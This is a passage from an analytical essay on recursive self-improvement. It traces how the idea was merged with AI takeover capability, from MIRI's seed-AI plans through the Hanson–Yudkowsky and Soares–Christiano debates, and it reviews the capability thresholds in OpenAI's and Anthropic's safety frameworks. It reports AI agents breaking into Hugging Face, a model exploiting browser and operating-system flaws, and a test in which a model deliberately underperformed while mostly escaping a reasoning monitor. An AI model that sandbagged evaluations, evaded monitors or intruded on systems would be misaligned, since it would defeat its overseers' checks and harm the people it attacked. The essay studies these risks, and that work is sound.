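An optimist could accept much of this. Some of Chalmers's critics objected that human intelligence depends on having a body and a culture, and he replied that builders could give an AI a robot body and put it among other intelligent systems, or simulate those surroundings. The AI's general ability would then come partly from its surroundings and not just from its skill at improving itself. Reed's argument is also weaker if the AI isn't confined to a sealed data centre. Leading AI companies already deploy their models widely,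 and he grants that they could build their own factories and record the workers. People can also do many things they have never practised, so some minds can transfer skill, even if present AI does so poorly.

The persuasion experiments do not settle whether ability transfers. AI systems beat champion debaters, but they did so in text, where Reed would expect them to do well. It would be better evidence for transfer if models improved rapidly at work that leaves little written record and that developers had not trained them to do.

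Even if an AI's skills don't transfer widely, skill at AI research may spread to related tasks, including dangerous ones such as hacking. Finding a flaw in training code has a lot in common with finding a flaw in a company's security. The agents that broke into Hugging Face may have needed little beyond programming skill and persistence. A self-improving AI might therefore become an excellent hacker long before it could run a factory.

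### Can an AI think its way to better predictions?

Benthall goes further than Reed and argues that an AI cannot get much more intelligent by rewriting itself, even in principle. He reasons that getting better at a task includes getting better at predicting what will happen in it. A hacker has to predict how a network will respond, and a manipulator has to predict how a person will. If an AI cannot make itself much better at predicting, it cannot start an intelligence explosion by itself.

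He models prediction with Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a belief when new evidence arrives:

P(hypothesis | data) = P(data | hypothesis) × P(hypothesis) ÷ P(data)

P(hypothesis), called the prior, is how probable the hypothesis seemed before the evidence. P(data | hypothesis) is how probable the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true, and P(data) is how probable the evidence is overall.

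Suppose that the system from the thought experiment tries to predict whether a chip supplier will accept a lower price. It starts at 50 per cent. The supplier then asks for a day to think, which 60 per cent of suppliers do if they are going to accept and 30 per cent do if they are not. The new probability is

(0.6 × 0.5) ÷ (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5) = 0.67

A computer a million times faster would also get 67 per cent. To do better, the system would have to find out something else about the supplier.

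Benthall lists four things that could improve a predictor and asks how far each could go:

| What could improve | How the AI could improve it | Where it stops |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Replace approximate calculations with better ones | At an exact calculation |
| Speed | Find faster algorithms | At the limit of the hardware |
| Prior | No intelligent way, since the prior is whatever the AI believes before it learns from data | Fixed from the start |
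| Data | Collect more informative evidence | No known limit, but this requires contact with the world |

An AI that only rewrites its own code can become faster and more accurate, but only up to a limit. To go further, it needs faster hardware and better data, and how hard those are to get depends on its surroundings. Benthall concludes that people worried about AI should pay more attention to who controls computing hardware and stored data. He concedes that the argument is not decisive.

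When Benthall posted the paper online, a commenter objected that it showed only that self-improvement must stop somewhere, which hardly anyone disputes. A limit far above the human level would not protect anyone. Chess illustrates this, because perfect play is an absolute limit, but programs well short of it still beat every human.

Another commenter pointed out that prediction would prevent an explosion only if it got harder at least in proportion to intelligence in the range just above the human level, and that Benthall had given little reason to expect this. The commenter also rejected his treatment of the prior, arguing that if reasoning were only applying Bayes' theorem, people would differ only in speed and information. Much of being clever lies in finding good approximations with little memory and data, and an AI could learn better starting assumptions from experience. An AI with internet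 access would also not run out of data soon, because the internet holds far more than it could process in a reasonable time.

These replies are convincing against the claim that no explosion can happen, but Benthall's point about data still helps explain why abilities might not spread. A system that makes training cheaper generates its own evidence, because every training run shows whether an idea worked. Thousands of training runs would teach it nothing about chip suppliers. It could therefore keep improving at AI research long after it had run short of evidence about people and factories. The internet would help fill the gap, since it contains the text of many contracts, trials and negotiations, but if Reed is right, it offers much less for most other work.

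### Research without a researcher

The transfer premise is most plausible for a system that does *all* of AI research. Such a system would have to choose what to work on, notice when a project was failing and allocate scarce computers, and these skills are also useful in a factory. But Drexler (2019) argues in *Reframing Superintelligence* that no single system has to do all of it.

Drexler describes AI research as a set of loosely connected tasks, such as developing training algorithms, writing benchmarks, searching for better network designs and designing chips, none of which requires general ability. Specialised tools could take over one task after another, and each better tool would help to build others, until people did little of the technical work. The technology as a whole would then improve recursively, although no part of it modified itself. He thinks this is a more direct path to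 an intelligence explosion than a single self-improving agent, which would be harder to build.

Drexler calls the outcome comprehensive AI services. A service is a task that a system performs for a client, such as translating a document, and developing new services is itself a service. A client might ask for a system that designs aircraft. Some tools would interpret the request, others would propose and train candidates, and others would look for flaws. The client would receive a finished product that no longer learns. Drexler stresses that learning and competence are separate. People use "intelligent" both for a child who learns quickly and for an expert who can already do a lot. The two are hard to separate in humans, but AI developers separate them whenever they release a fixed version of a model.

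This is only partly a case of self-improvement without general ability. No single tool is general, but Drexler defines general intelligence as an open-ended ability to develop new capabilities, and the services have that collectively. In a talk published in Effective Altruism's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2018), he said that "comprehensive" has the same role as "general" in "artificial general intelligence". The services lack a goal of their own and the persistence to pursue it when a plan fails, so the client supplies both. The man who wants to open a clinic would become formidable with their help, but they would do nothing about the clinic without him.

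The services therefore lack only a fairly small piece, an agent that places the requests instead of the human client. If somebody builds one, the whole collection starts to behave like the machine Drexler hoped to avoid. He acknowledges that there is "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents, that the services would make such agents easier to build, and that somebody will probably build them unless others actively prevent it. There is also a commercial reason to build them, because a person who wants to make money and does not care how would rather have an agent that finds the opportunities than a long menu of services. Since 2019, developers have moved in that direction, training single models on very broad data and selling them as agents.

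Drexler hopes that the services will come first, so that people can use them to build strong defences before any dangerous agent exists. He argues that even in the classic stories of runaway AI, skill at improving algorithms comes before the ability to model the world and seize control of it, which is the reverse of the order KvmanThinking expected. The stories follow this order because the AI in them becomes dangerous by improving itself. The order may not hold in reality, where some AI agents could already break into companies while people still directed most AI research.

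### Which loops could stay narrow

Whether a loop stays narrow depends mainly on the test a change must pass to be kept. The system in the thought experiment keeps changes that make training cheaper. A loop that designs chips keeps changes that make the chips faster, and a loop that rewrites a programming agent's harness keeps changes that make more programs run correctly. These tests do not reward skill at negotiating or planning against an opponent, however many times the loop repeats, so the loops could stay narrow for as long as their owners wanted. But the cheaper training and faster chips they produce help with any model, including a very general one.

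A loop that improves general-purpose models cannot stay narrow in this way, because general ability is the aim of the research. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic sell their models to people in many kinds of work and test each new model on a wide range of tasks. When their AI systems help with the research, they help make AI more general, whether or not skill at research transfers to anything else, because the developers train the other skills directly. Chalmers notes that a system far below the human level could in principle start the loop, if each version could build a successor with greater overall intelligence.

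Reed thinks the industry is following a strategy between these cases, concentrating on programming and AI research first and expecting everything else to come quickly afterwards. General ability would then lag behind research skill until AI systems had practised dealing with people, factories and opponents. A company could shorten the lag by starting to deploy them in those settings before the research was fully automated.

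## How the two ideas came to be treated as one

Reed expects skill at AI research to arrive first and most other abilities later. The people who first planned to build a self-improving AI did not expect such a gap. They wanted a program that would rewrite itself until it was more intelligent than any human, and they assumed it would then be powerful enough to protect the world.

### The seed AI project

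In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (2000) proposed building a seed AI that would start out less intelligent than a human but could redesign itself. Each redesign would make it better at the next one, until it passed the human level. He wanted to finish by 2010, preferably by 2005, because he feared that a war fought with nanotechnology (machines built on the scale of molecules) might destroy humanity first.

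Yudkowsky's plan opens by defining the Singularity in two ways within a few lines. The older definition, the creation of greater-than-human intelligence, is about cognitive ability. The definition he gave as his own movement's goal, the existence of "at least one transhuman with enough power to prevent catastrophe", is about power. The opening statement goes from one to the other without addressing the possibility that a more intelligent AI might lack that power, for example if it foresaw a war but no government would listen to it.

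Yudkowsky also had a reason to expect self-improvement to come early. He thought source code was the natural habitat of a computer-based mind, as the savannah was for early humans. People have a visual cortex, which makes seeing easy, but no "codic cortex" for understanding programs. If he was right, an AI could be far better than people at rewriting itself while still being worse than them at most other things.

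At first Yudkowsky hoped that volunteers would write the basic software together and that an industry would grow up around it. The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which he co-founded in July 2000 and which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), soon preferred a private team. In January 2001 he wrote in a message, *Re: What's in store for 2008?*, that he had figured out how to build the seed AI himself on a Beowulf network, a cluster of ordinary computers. The Institute became a tax-exempt charity that year. According to its announcement, published by the Foresight Institute as *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*, its long-term purpose was to "directly implement" the Singularity.

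Even then, recursive self-improvement was not the only reason the Institute gave for expecting AI to overtake people. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) also mentioned that developers could add computing power and that transistors are much faster than neurons. In the same paragraph, he called it "conservative" to assume that nobody could forcibly constrain such an AI. This is a sensible assumption for safety planning, but it is not evidence that an AI could overcome every constraint. Readers who saw rapid improvement and the failure of all constraints described together could easily think that the first would cause the second.

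The Singularity Institute moved away from its plan to build a seed AI, and by 2011 it described its task as making sure that advanced machine intelligence benefits society. At some point an editor flagged LessWrong's wiki entry on seed AI as out of date because it still described the Institute as trying to build one.

### The debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky

In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky debated in a long series of blog posts whether generally intelligent AI could improve itself very quickly. The question presupposed general ability and left open what the improved AI could do against opposition. Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013) later published the posts as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*.

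Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool. Tools often help to improve other tools, as when a better lathe makes better drills and the drills make a better lathe. UberTool claims to have found a set of tools that improve each other so strongly that it can develop them in secret and then "take over the world", by which Hanson meant that its costs would be low enough for it to enter and dominate most industries. He counted at most three bursts of mutual improvement in history that had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

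The closest real case Hanson knew was that of the engineer Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to use computers to build tools that would help people build better tools. In 1968 his team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. But Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team dispersed. Hanson noted that the tools had not made the team radically productive, even at improving tools. He thought most tools need a few big insights and thousands of small ones from a large community. He asked why it was any more reasonable to expect that a small team of AI minds, or a single one, would "rapidly improve themselves and take over the world".

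That phrase joins the two claims, which are more clearly connected for UberTool than for an AI. A company with very low costs takes over markets because customers prefer its products. If an AI's customers realised what it was doing and stopped buying, it would need some other way to win.

Yudkowsky replied that AI differed from Engelbart's project in what he called recursivity, the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its next effort. He believed that this and a few related factors explained why human brains had taken over the world and Engelbart had not. But people did not redesign their own brains, so the human case was not an example of the loop Yudkowsky planned to build. He did distinguish power from motive. When Hanson seemed to treat any dominant AI as unfriendly, Yudkowsky objected that a mind more powerful than all others might never kill anyone or tell anyone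 what to do.

Much of what the two disagreed about was how far a machine could surpass people and how general it would be, rather than recursive self-improvement. A participant in a later discussion, defending Yudkowsky, summarised his case for a sudden and local takeoff. The summary included the claims that fairly simple algorithms could improve on the human brain, that a general mind is more than a collection of narrow modules, and that humans are nowhere near the upper limit of intelligence. These claims could all be true of an AI designed entirely by people.

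Yudkowsky came close to acknowledging this after DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, a predecessor of AlphaZero that learned Go without studying human games. In about two years, Go programs had gone from never threatening a professional to being far better than all of them. He wrote that most of his argument for FOOM had been about self-improvement, but that Go showed "you don't even need self-improvement to get things that look like FOOM". The example also fits a less dramatic explanation, which one participant attributed to the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. Few companies had been competing to build Go programs, so one of them had room to make a large jump. Such a jump is less likely in an industry where many companies already spend heavily.

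### Bostrom's book and its readers

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* has a separate term, "decisive strategic advantage", for the power that a catastrophe requires. A system with this advantage could do as it pleased, and nobody on Earth could stop it. But the book uses both claims to argue that a system could gain this advantage. James Fodor's essay *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* (2018) reconstructs the argument and traces the support for this premise to chapters 3 to 6, which include the equation for the speed of improvement and the list of cognitive superpowers.

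Near the end of the book, Bostrom further merges the two ideas by comparing humans facing an intelligence explosion to small children playing with a bomb, a famous line quoted in Müller and Cannon's *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (2021). A bomb does its damage by exploding, whereas an intelligence explosion only produces a more intelligent system.

Some readers took Bostrom's book to mean that a superintelligent AI would have almost unlimited power. In his review, the computer scientist Ernest Davis wrote that Bostrom believed such an AI could achieve "virtual omnipotence" and easily outsmart eight billion people working together. MIRI's *Davis on AI capability and motivation* replied that these claims were stronger than Bostrom's own, and that he never said intelligence could produce omnipotence. The correction is fair, but it doesn't settle how much power short of omnipotence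 would be enough.

Popular accounts linked the two ideas even more closely. In *Tegmark's Book of Foom*, Hanson reviews a book by the physicist Max Tegmark that opens with a fictional takeover. A small team starts a self-improving system that works only on programming AI systems. It is worse than people at this task at first, but within five hours it has redesigned its software four times and become superhuman at it, and so it "could also teach itself all other human skills". The story depends on abilities rising together, which Chalmers treated as an open question.

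### Ngo's criticism and Soares's defence

By 2021 language models were improving quickly without rewriting themselves, and the old focus on self-improvement had begun to look odd. In a series of conversations, Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, asked Yudkowsky roughly why he had spent so much time on the subject, and whether this was a sign of poor reasoning about advanced AI (Soares and Bensinger, *Why all the fuss about recursive self-improvement?*, 2022). Soares, who then led MIRI, had heard similar complaints from others at OpenAI and at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy.

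Soares gives a historical defence. Around 2008, he writes, most people either ignored the subject or held one of two views that MIRI considered wrong. One was that AI could not far surpass humans, and the other was that it could, but that the world would keep growing at its usual pace. Soares places the inventor Ray Kurzweil in the second group because Kurzweil expected Moore's law to continue unchanged even after AI could contribute to AI research. He describes Hanson as claiming that human power lies in culture, so superintelligences could not outstrip the rest of humanity.

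Against these views, recursive self-improvement was a conservative argument because it did not assume which kind of AI people would build first. If AI research is something minds do, a good enough artificial mind can do it too, and AI will not stop at the human level. Soares says the important conclusion was always that a sufficiently smart AI would rapidly improve until it left humans "in the dust", not that people should expect a seed AI. In his opinion, AlphaZero then confirmed that machines could greatly surpass people, even without recursive self-improvement.

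Soares also allowed for a catastrophe without self-improvement. If the first highly capable AI has a complicated, untidy mind, it might master nanotechnology well enough to kill everyone before it understands itself well enough to improve its own design. He said the big update of the previous decade was that people might "fumble their way" to an AI that can do extraordinary things before it does much self-improvement. He still gave self-improvement a decent chance of mattering early, and expected it to make alignment even harder.

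The defence is more convincing about the argument than about the people who made it. A commenter on the essay objected that it was misleading, because the Singularity Institute had intended to build a seed AI. The commenter pointed to the Institute's website from about 2006 and to a 2011 debate in which Yudkowsky jokingly called it the "Institute for Carefully Programmed Intelligence Explosions". The documents from 2000 and 2001 support the commenter. Soares says that a seed AI was Yudkowsky's best guess before deep learning, the training of large neural networks, began to work well, and he accepts that MIRI was slow to recognise how far deep learning might go. In January 2015 he himself gave it only a 10 to 40 per cent chance of leading all the way to general AI. But he plays down how much the seed AI guess had shaped the Institute's purpose.

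The dispute matters because self-improvement only has to be one possible route for the argument that AI can surpass people to hold. A plan to prevent a catastrophe by building a seed AI requires that self-improvement actually work and that it bring general ability and power with it. For about its first decade, the Institute had practical reasons to think of self-improvement, general ability and power as parts of one project.

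### Christiano's reply

Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, replied under the essay that Soares had still missed a key part of the disagreement. Christiano accepted that AI would help improve AI, and he thought Hanson did too. In Hanson's book *The Age of Em*, computer emulations of human brains come first, and within a few years there are stranger AI systems that can double their own productivity in weeks. So Hanson and Yudkowsky mostly disagreed about what would happen before such systems existed, and about how fast and how locally the loop of AI improving AI would run.

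Christiano starts from the view that improving AI is one of many things people do. If AI were about as good as humans at everything, it would become superhuman at AI research at roughly the same time as at other work. In reality abilities will arrive at different times, and he guessed, with even odds of being right, that AI would surpass people at somewhere between 15 and 60 per cent of tasks before it surpassed them at AI research. Within AI research, machines would take over some parts while people still added value in others, so progress would speed up over years rather than weeks. By the time AI could transform research, it would already be doing remarkable things elsewhere, and companies would share its improvements as they share ideas now.

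He contrasted this with his reading of Yudkowsky, in which everything depends on a critical point. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky treats the returns on cognitive reinvestment as the key issue, meaning how much further ability an AI gains by using its ability to improve itself. A simplified measure of this is k, the number of further improvements that each improvement enables the AI to find and make.

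Suppose an AI starts with ten improvements. If k is 0.8, they lead to 8 more on average, those lead to 6.4, and the chain dies out after about 50 improvements in all. If k is 1.2, the ten lead to 12, then 14.4, and the twentieth round produces about 383. A small difference in k can therefore separate a chain that ends from one that grows without limit, as in a nuclear reactor. On this view, an AI could look unimpressive while people did most of the work of improving it, pass the point where k equals 1 because of a single innovation, and surpass everyone soon afterwards.

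Christiano thought this model too simple to be meaningful in practice. Even very weak systems can have k above 1, he wrote, and the real question is how long a system takes to make a given kind of improvement. In the example, twenty rounds with k at 1.2 take less than three weeks if each lasts a day, and forty years if each lasts two years. He expected k to be above 1 well before takeoff, while AI was still improving slowly by human standards, so there would be no visible change when k passed 1.

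A sudden start would require an AI to be much better at AI research than at nearly everything else. Christiano traced this expectation to the idea of the codic cortex, a sense for code that humans lack, and thought the evidence had gone against it. AI systems learned to code from human programmers, with the same tools and in similar styles, rather than through a new sense. Since then, AI has become unusually good at programming compared with most other work. But if Reed is right, this is because there is a large written record of programs and programs are easy to check. That explanation differs from Yudkowsky's and gives no reason to expect a sudden jump.

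Christiano also made testable forecasts. He expected that once AI was doubling the pace of AI research, technically similar systems would be producing at least hundreds of billions of dollars of value a year in other fields, and his median estimate was closer to a trillion. That forecast can be tested against later records of AI revenue and research speed. He expected the most powerful systems to come from large laboratories with computing budgets of at least hundreds of millions of dollars. He thought individual innovations might cut the computing needed for an impressive result by a factor of two or perhaps ten, but not a hundred. He gave about even odds that a fair observer would later attribute most of the progress to larger models, better training data, gradual technical gains and better ways of combining models into teams.

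He gave a reasonable probability to the world economy doubling within one year before it had ever doubled over four years, but a very low one to a takeoff that happened within weeks or was driven by a small team. His forecasts also affect what alignment research should look like. If the systems that will do AI research resemble present ones, people can study how to align them now and use what they learn on the systems that follow.

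One participant thought Christiano was underestimating how abruptly research skill could appear. The participant argued that a language model able to combine two distant fields in one useful paper may arrive without any earlier model that could do half of it. An AI with expert knowledge of neuroscience, chips and training methods might then find hundredfold efficiency gains. Christiano answered that AI will develop more efficient designs slightly faster than people before it develops them radically faster. They disagree mainly because a smooth rise in overall quality can still hide sudden changes in particular skills.

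### Soares's answer

Soares replied that his view was "not particularly founded on RSI". He based his disagreement with Christiano, who expected ordinary training methods to keep producing ordinary progress, on a comparison with evolution. Natural selection pushed humans past some point that chimpanzees had not reached, and then a process that was neither natural selection nor recursive self-improvement drove enormous gains. Soares thought similar shocks could happen again. He thought self-improvement would make such a shock larger, but would be easier to start in a "clean mind" than in a huge opaque model. It might not become relevant until the most dangerous period was over, although he guessed that some self-modification would play a part.

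He therefore cares about whichever comes first, the point that separates humans from chimpanzees or the point at which an AI can recursively improve itself. There might be other critical points that nobody foresees. He then guessed that in the past he or Yudkowsky, or both, had been "conflating RSI thresholds with other critical thresholds", perhaps because they had not kept track of the difference, and he apologised for the confusion. Yudkowsky did not make this admission himself, but it is still the clearest acknowledgement by anyone at MIRI that the two ideas had been treated as one.

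Given this answer, Soares's claim needs its own evidence. A participant asked whether anything in machine learning seemed to have such thresholds, or whether the argument rested entirely on comparing humans with chimpanzees. Another replied that many things often fall into place at once in science, and that starting a new field is a bigger change than improving an old one. People also did not need separate mental mechanisms for astrophysics, economics and biotechnology. The sciences all emerged within a few decades or centuries, so an AI capable of one might soon be capable of the rest.

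This supports the idea that ability can be general. It is weaker evidence for a sudden threshold in the mind itself, because modern brains are far older than modern science. Accumulated knowledge made the difference, which is close to what Hanson had claimed about culture. An AI might absorb that knowledge much faster than people built it up, but then the speed would come from learning what humans already knew, and both sides could cite it as support.

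### Speed and height

Soares says MIRI was arguing against two views, one that AI cannot rise far above humans and the other that it will, but at an ordinary pace. The first is about how capable AI can become, and the second is about how quickly it gets there. Recursive self-improvement seemed to refute both, which made it easy to stop distinguishing them.

An AI that doubled in ability every two years, as in Thorstad's calculation, would be about a thousand times as capable after two decades, but nobody would call this an explosion. An AI that doubled three times in three months and then stopped would have improved extremely fast, but it would be only eight times as capable. If a thousandfold increase is enough to overcome organised resistance and an eightfold increase is not, the slow AI is the dangerous one, although people would have two decades to prepare for it.

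AlphaZero illustrates how evidence on one question can be misapplied to the other. It quickly surpassed human ability in a narrow field, which shows that human level is not a natural ceiling. But its learning method never changed, so its results are not evidence that an AI can keep accelerating by improving its own ability to improve.

### Different thresholds

Soares's concession was about two thresholds, but a takeover would require crossing a third. A system could cross any one of the three without crossing both of the others.

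| Threshold | What it means to cross it | An example |
|---|---|---|
| k above 1 | Each improvement leads to more than one further improvement | A system that keeps making AI training cheaper and can do nothing else |
| General ability of the human kind | Skill carries over to fields the mind did not develop for | People, who have never redesigned their brains |
| Takeover capability | The system has enough power to take control from humanity | Karnofsky's several hundred million cooperating copies, with no self-improvement |

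Mistaking one threshold for another can make people worry too early or too late. A company that announced k had passed 1 might alarm the public, although Christiano thinks k could pass 1 long before AI is dangerous. A regulator that watched only for k above 1 could miss a general system that had never improved itself. How useful any such test is for safety depends on how far apart the thresholds turn out to be. The comparison between humans and chimpanzees cannot show this, because people have crossed only one of the three.

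### Different senses of intelligence

The word "intelligence" makes the claims look more closely connected than they are. Fodor finds three meanings of it in Bostrom's book. The broadest is the ability to do most or all of the cognitive tasks that humans can do. Another is a single quantity, like IQ, that can go up or down. The third is skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to an end.

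Bostrom's case for self-improvement begins with the broad meaning of intelligence. A machine that beats people at all cognitive tasks will also beat them at designing AI, because that is a cognitive task. But his growth equation needs a single quantity that rises at a rate depending on its own level. Fodor argues that human abilities are too varied to be treated as one quantity. Improving a machine with such varied abilities might mean improving many separate skills in the right balance. If intelligence is a single quantity instead, the equation can apply, but a machine with a lot of it might do very well on IQ tests and be useless at building AI. The same problem affects Bostrom's superpowers, since skill at planning does not by itself bring fluent language or the ability to manipulate people.

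In reply to Fodor's objection, a commenter called the single quantity a red herring, because an AI could make progress on several abilities at once. Suppose an AI's skills at programming and chip design both start at 1, and each rises every year by half the other's current level. Both reach 1.5 after one year, 2.25 after two and about 58 after ten, so they grow exponentially without a single variable called intelligence. But if the AI's skill at negotiation also starts at 1 and gains nothing from the other two, it is still 1 after ten years. Fodor's objection is therefore not a good argument against explosive growth, but it is a good argument against assuming that growth reaches every ability.

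The philosophy paper *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* argues against the related view that AI advances along one line, from narrow to human-level general intelligence and then to superintelligence. It builds on the philosopher Susan Schneider's idea of "savant" systems, which are superhuman in some areas and far below people in others. If the one-line view were right, any AI that had improved a lot would be nearer to superintelligence, but a savant system can improve a lot without getting nearer.

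Müller and Cannon find another switch in meaning, between general and instrumental intelligence. They reduce the usual argument to two premises: that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, which is Bostrom's orthogonality thesis. They believe each premise is true, but in a different sense of "intelligence". The first relies on general intelligence, like that of humans but greater, and the second only on instrumental intelligence, the ability to find good means to a goal that someone else has set.

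Müller and Cannon illustrate the difference with a foot soldier and a general. The soldier looks for good ways to carry out an order. The general has to notice when the problem has changed, and may decide to lose a battle to win the war. An AI that plays Go is like a very good soldier, because it can consider only the board. To become dangerous, it would have to reason about the world outside the game, for example that it cannot win if someone turns it off, or that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent to lose. But Müller and Cannon ask why a system able to think of these things could not also think that some things matter more than winning at Go. If it could, it might revise its goal.

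The first half of this argument is persuasive, but the second is weaker, because an AI could question a goal and still keep it. Fodor makes a similar point about machines with absurd goals, and one reply is that people with a deep knowledge of literature and a talent for moral philosophy have still wanted terrible things. Müller and Cannon discuss the possibility that an AI would see what is right and not be moved by it, but they consider this an extra assumption that would need its own defence. The danger also requires only that an AI might keep a harmful goal, and the ability to reflect doesn't rule that out.

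Müller and Cannon argue that AI could still be dangerous without superintelligence or a singularity. Systems with only instrumental intelligence could cause very great damage, perhaps even a catastrophe, if people designed or used them badly.

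## How developers measure and limit the two separately

OpenAI and Anthropic have each published a safety framework under which they test new models against thresholds and add protections when a model crosses one. Both companies assess how well a model does AI research separately from how much it could help with particular harms, such as a cyberattack or a biological weapon. Neither has a threshold for general ability as a whole. Dangerous skills are easier to test than general ability, but those tests cover only some of the obstacles that a system could get past.

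### Thresholds for research and for harm

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, published in April 2025, covers biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, and sets a High and a Critical level for each. In self-improvement, a model is High if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with what researchers had in 2024. It is Critical if it can do AI research entirely without people, as shown either by an agent that outperforms human research scientists or by new generations of models arriving in a fifth of the time they took in 2024, sustained for several months.

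The thresholds for harm describe quite different abilities. A model is High in biology and chemistry if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes two ways a model can reach Critical in cybersecurity. It can find unknown security flaws in many well-defended, critical systems and develop working exploits for them without human help, or it can devise and carry out new attack strategies against well-defended targets given only a broad goal. A model that does the second has something close to general ability, because it has to work out for itself how to beat opponents, but it has shown this in only one domain.

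The required protections also differ. According to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, a High rating in biology or cybersecurity requires security controls and, before a public release, safeguards against misuse. A High rating in self-improvement requires only the security controls. This makes some sense, because malicious customers are not the people most likely to start an intelligence explosion. But security controls mainly stop outsiders from stealing a model and don't limit what the company does with it. The commentary adds that OpenAI had not yet specified how it would respond to a Critical rating. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

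Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4 as of July, has one threshold for help with known chemical and biological weapons, CB-1, and a higher one for novel weapons. Its threshold for AI research concerns the speed of progress, and Anthropic originally described it as AI compressing two years of progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Readers pointed out that this could mean either that AI capabilities advance twice as fast or that researchers become twice as productive. In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it meant the speed of capability progress. The two can differ because researchers who write code twice as fast may still wait just as long for their experiments to finish.

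### Models that crossed only one kind

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, is the clearest case of a model crossing one kind of threshold and not the other. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), its safety report, rates the model Critical in cybersecurity and High in biology and chemistry, but below High in self-improvement.

For the cybersecurity rating, OpenAI's experts asked Astra to find and exploit unknown flaws in a widely used browser and an operating system. They could supervise it for safety and check the results, but could not give it ideas. Astra succeeded against a version of the browser that lacked some protections after 29 hours, and against the official version after another 12. It succeeded against the operating system within 12 hours. An outside company, Irregular, found that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6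 Sol. But Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, so the Critical rating is based mainly on OpenAI's own tests.

The self-improvement tests are practical research tasks. In one, Astra had to find the causes of 41 real bugs that had taken OpenAI's researchers hours or days to fix. It scored 78 per cent, or about 32 of the 41, which was better than Sol but below the score OpenAI treats as a sign of High ability. In another, the model gets one chip and must shorten the time a program takes to train a small language model to a set quality. The score is the share of the original time saved. The best human solution scores 72 per cent, which makes training about 3.6 times as fast. Astra did better than Sol here too, but OpenAI cautions that tuning a small model does not show an ability to run the largest training projects.

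These ratings show that a model can acquire a skill its developer considers extremely dangerous before it comes close to automating the developer's research. They don't show that Astra is better at breaking into computers than at AI research in absolute terms, because the two scales have no common unit and OpenAI chose where to draw each line. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) also reports that Astra was OpenAI's first model for which other models played a significant role in supervising the training.

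In July, Anthropic similarly treated Claude Opus 5 as having CB-1 capabilities, but judged that the model was "not close to substituting" for the company's research staff and did not speed up progress enough to cross the research threshold.

Outside experts have questioned how companies apply their thresholds. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI continued to treat GPT-5.6 as High in cybersecurity. In Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026), Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said that if the breach did not count as Critical, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked. Another expert thought OpenAI might require a more severe flaw, such as one that gives an attacker deep control over an operating system. A dangerous model's category can therefore depend on how its developer interprets the threshold's wording.

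Threshold tests also assume that the model is trying. When OpenAI instructed Astra to underperform on a test of dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 85 to 69 per cent. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read its written reasoning caught fewer than 11 per cent of the deliberate mistakes. The same monitor had caught nearly all of Sol's. Because Astra was following instructions, the result is not evidence that it hid any ability during its own assessment. But OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch a model that tried to underperform covertly.

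### How much AI speeds up AI research

Most measurements of self-improvement come from the companies themselves. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* that Claude wrote over 80 per cent of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. Claude "led" 26 per cent of Anthropic's research in August, up from under 1 per cent in February, but these research figures rely on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

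A large share of the work does not imply an equally large gain in speed. If an AI took over 26 per cent of a project and did its part instantly, while the other 74 per cent took as long as before, the project would run only

1 ÷ 0.74 = 1.35

times as fast. The share of code is harder still to interpret, because an AI can write thousands of lines that nobody would otherwise have bothered to write.

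METR, the organisation behind the time horizon, has tried to measure the speed of progress directly. It worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, with access to unpublished results, training data and staff. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR compared Anthropic's recent pace of progress with its pace between March 2024 and October 2025.

| What METR looked at | Result | How strong the evidence is |
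|---|---|---|
| Progress on the benchmark index that Anthropic uses | 1.9 times the earlier pace | 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Overall progress on well-defined tasks | About twice the earlier pace | METR thinks the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 |
| Share of the acceleration due to the use of AI | About 80 per cent | Very uncertain |
| Staff estimates in informal polls of how much faster they worked | Up to 12 times | Very weak |

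The gap between 12 times and 1.9 times shows why surveys are a poor guide. People put little effort into their answers, and a person who finishes a task faster does not necessarily make the whole company faster. METR (2026) had raised similar concerns in May, in its review of the research section of Anthropic's February risk report. METR concluded that the report did not adequately support its case, partly because the staff survey was small and its questions imprecise. It also noted that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility of AI speeding up research substantially before automating all of it.

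That possibility now looks real. METR was confident that faster growth in computing did not explain the acceleration. Anthropic's staff said they used AI mainly as an assistant, although there were signs that autonomous work would soon matter more. Under the broad definition of recursive self-improvement, this is strong evidence that the loop has begun to affect the speed of progress, though it does not meet Anthropic's strict definition.

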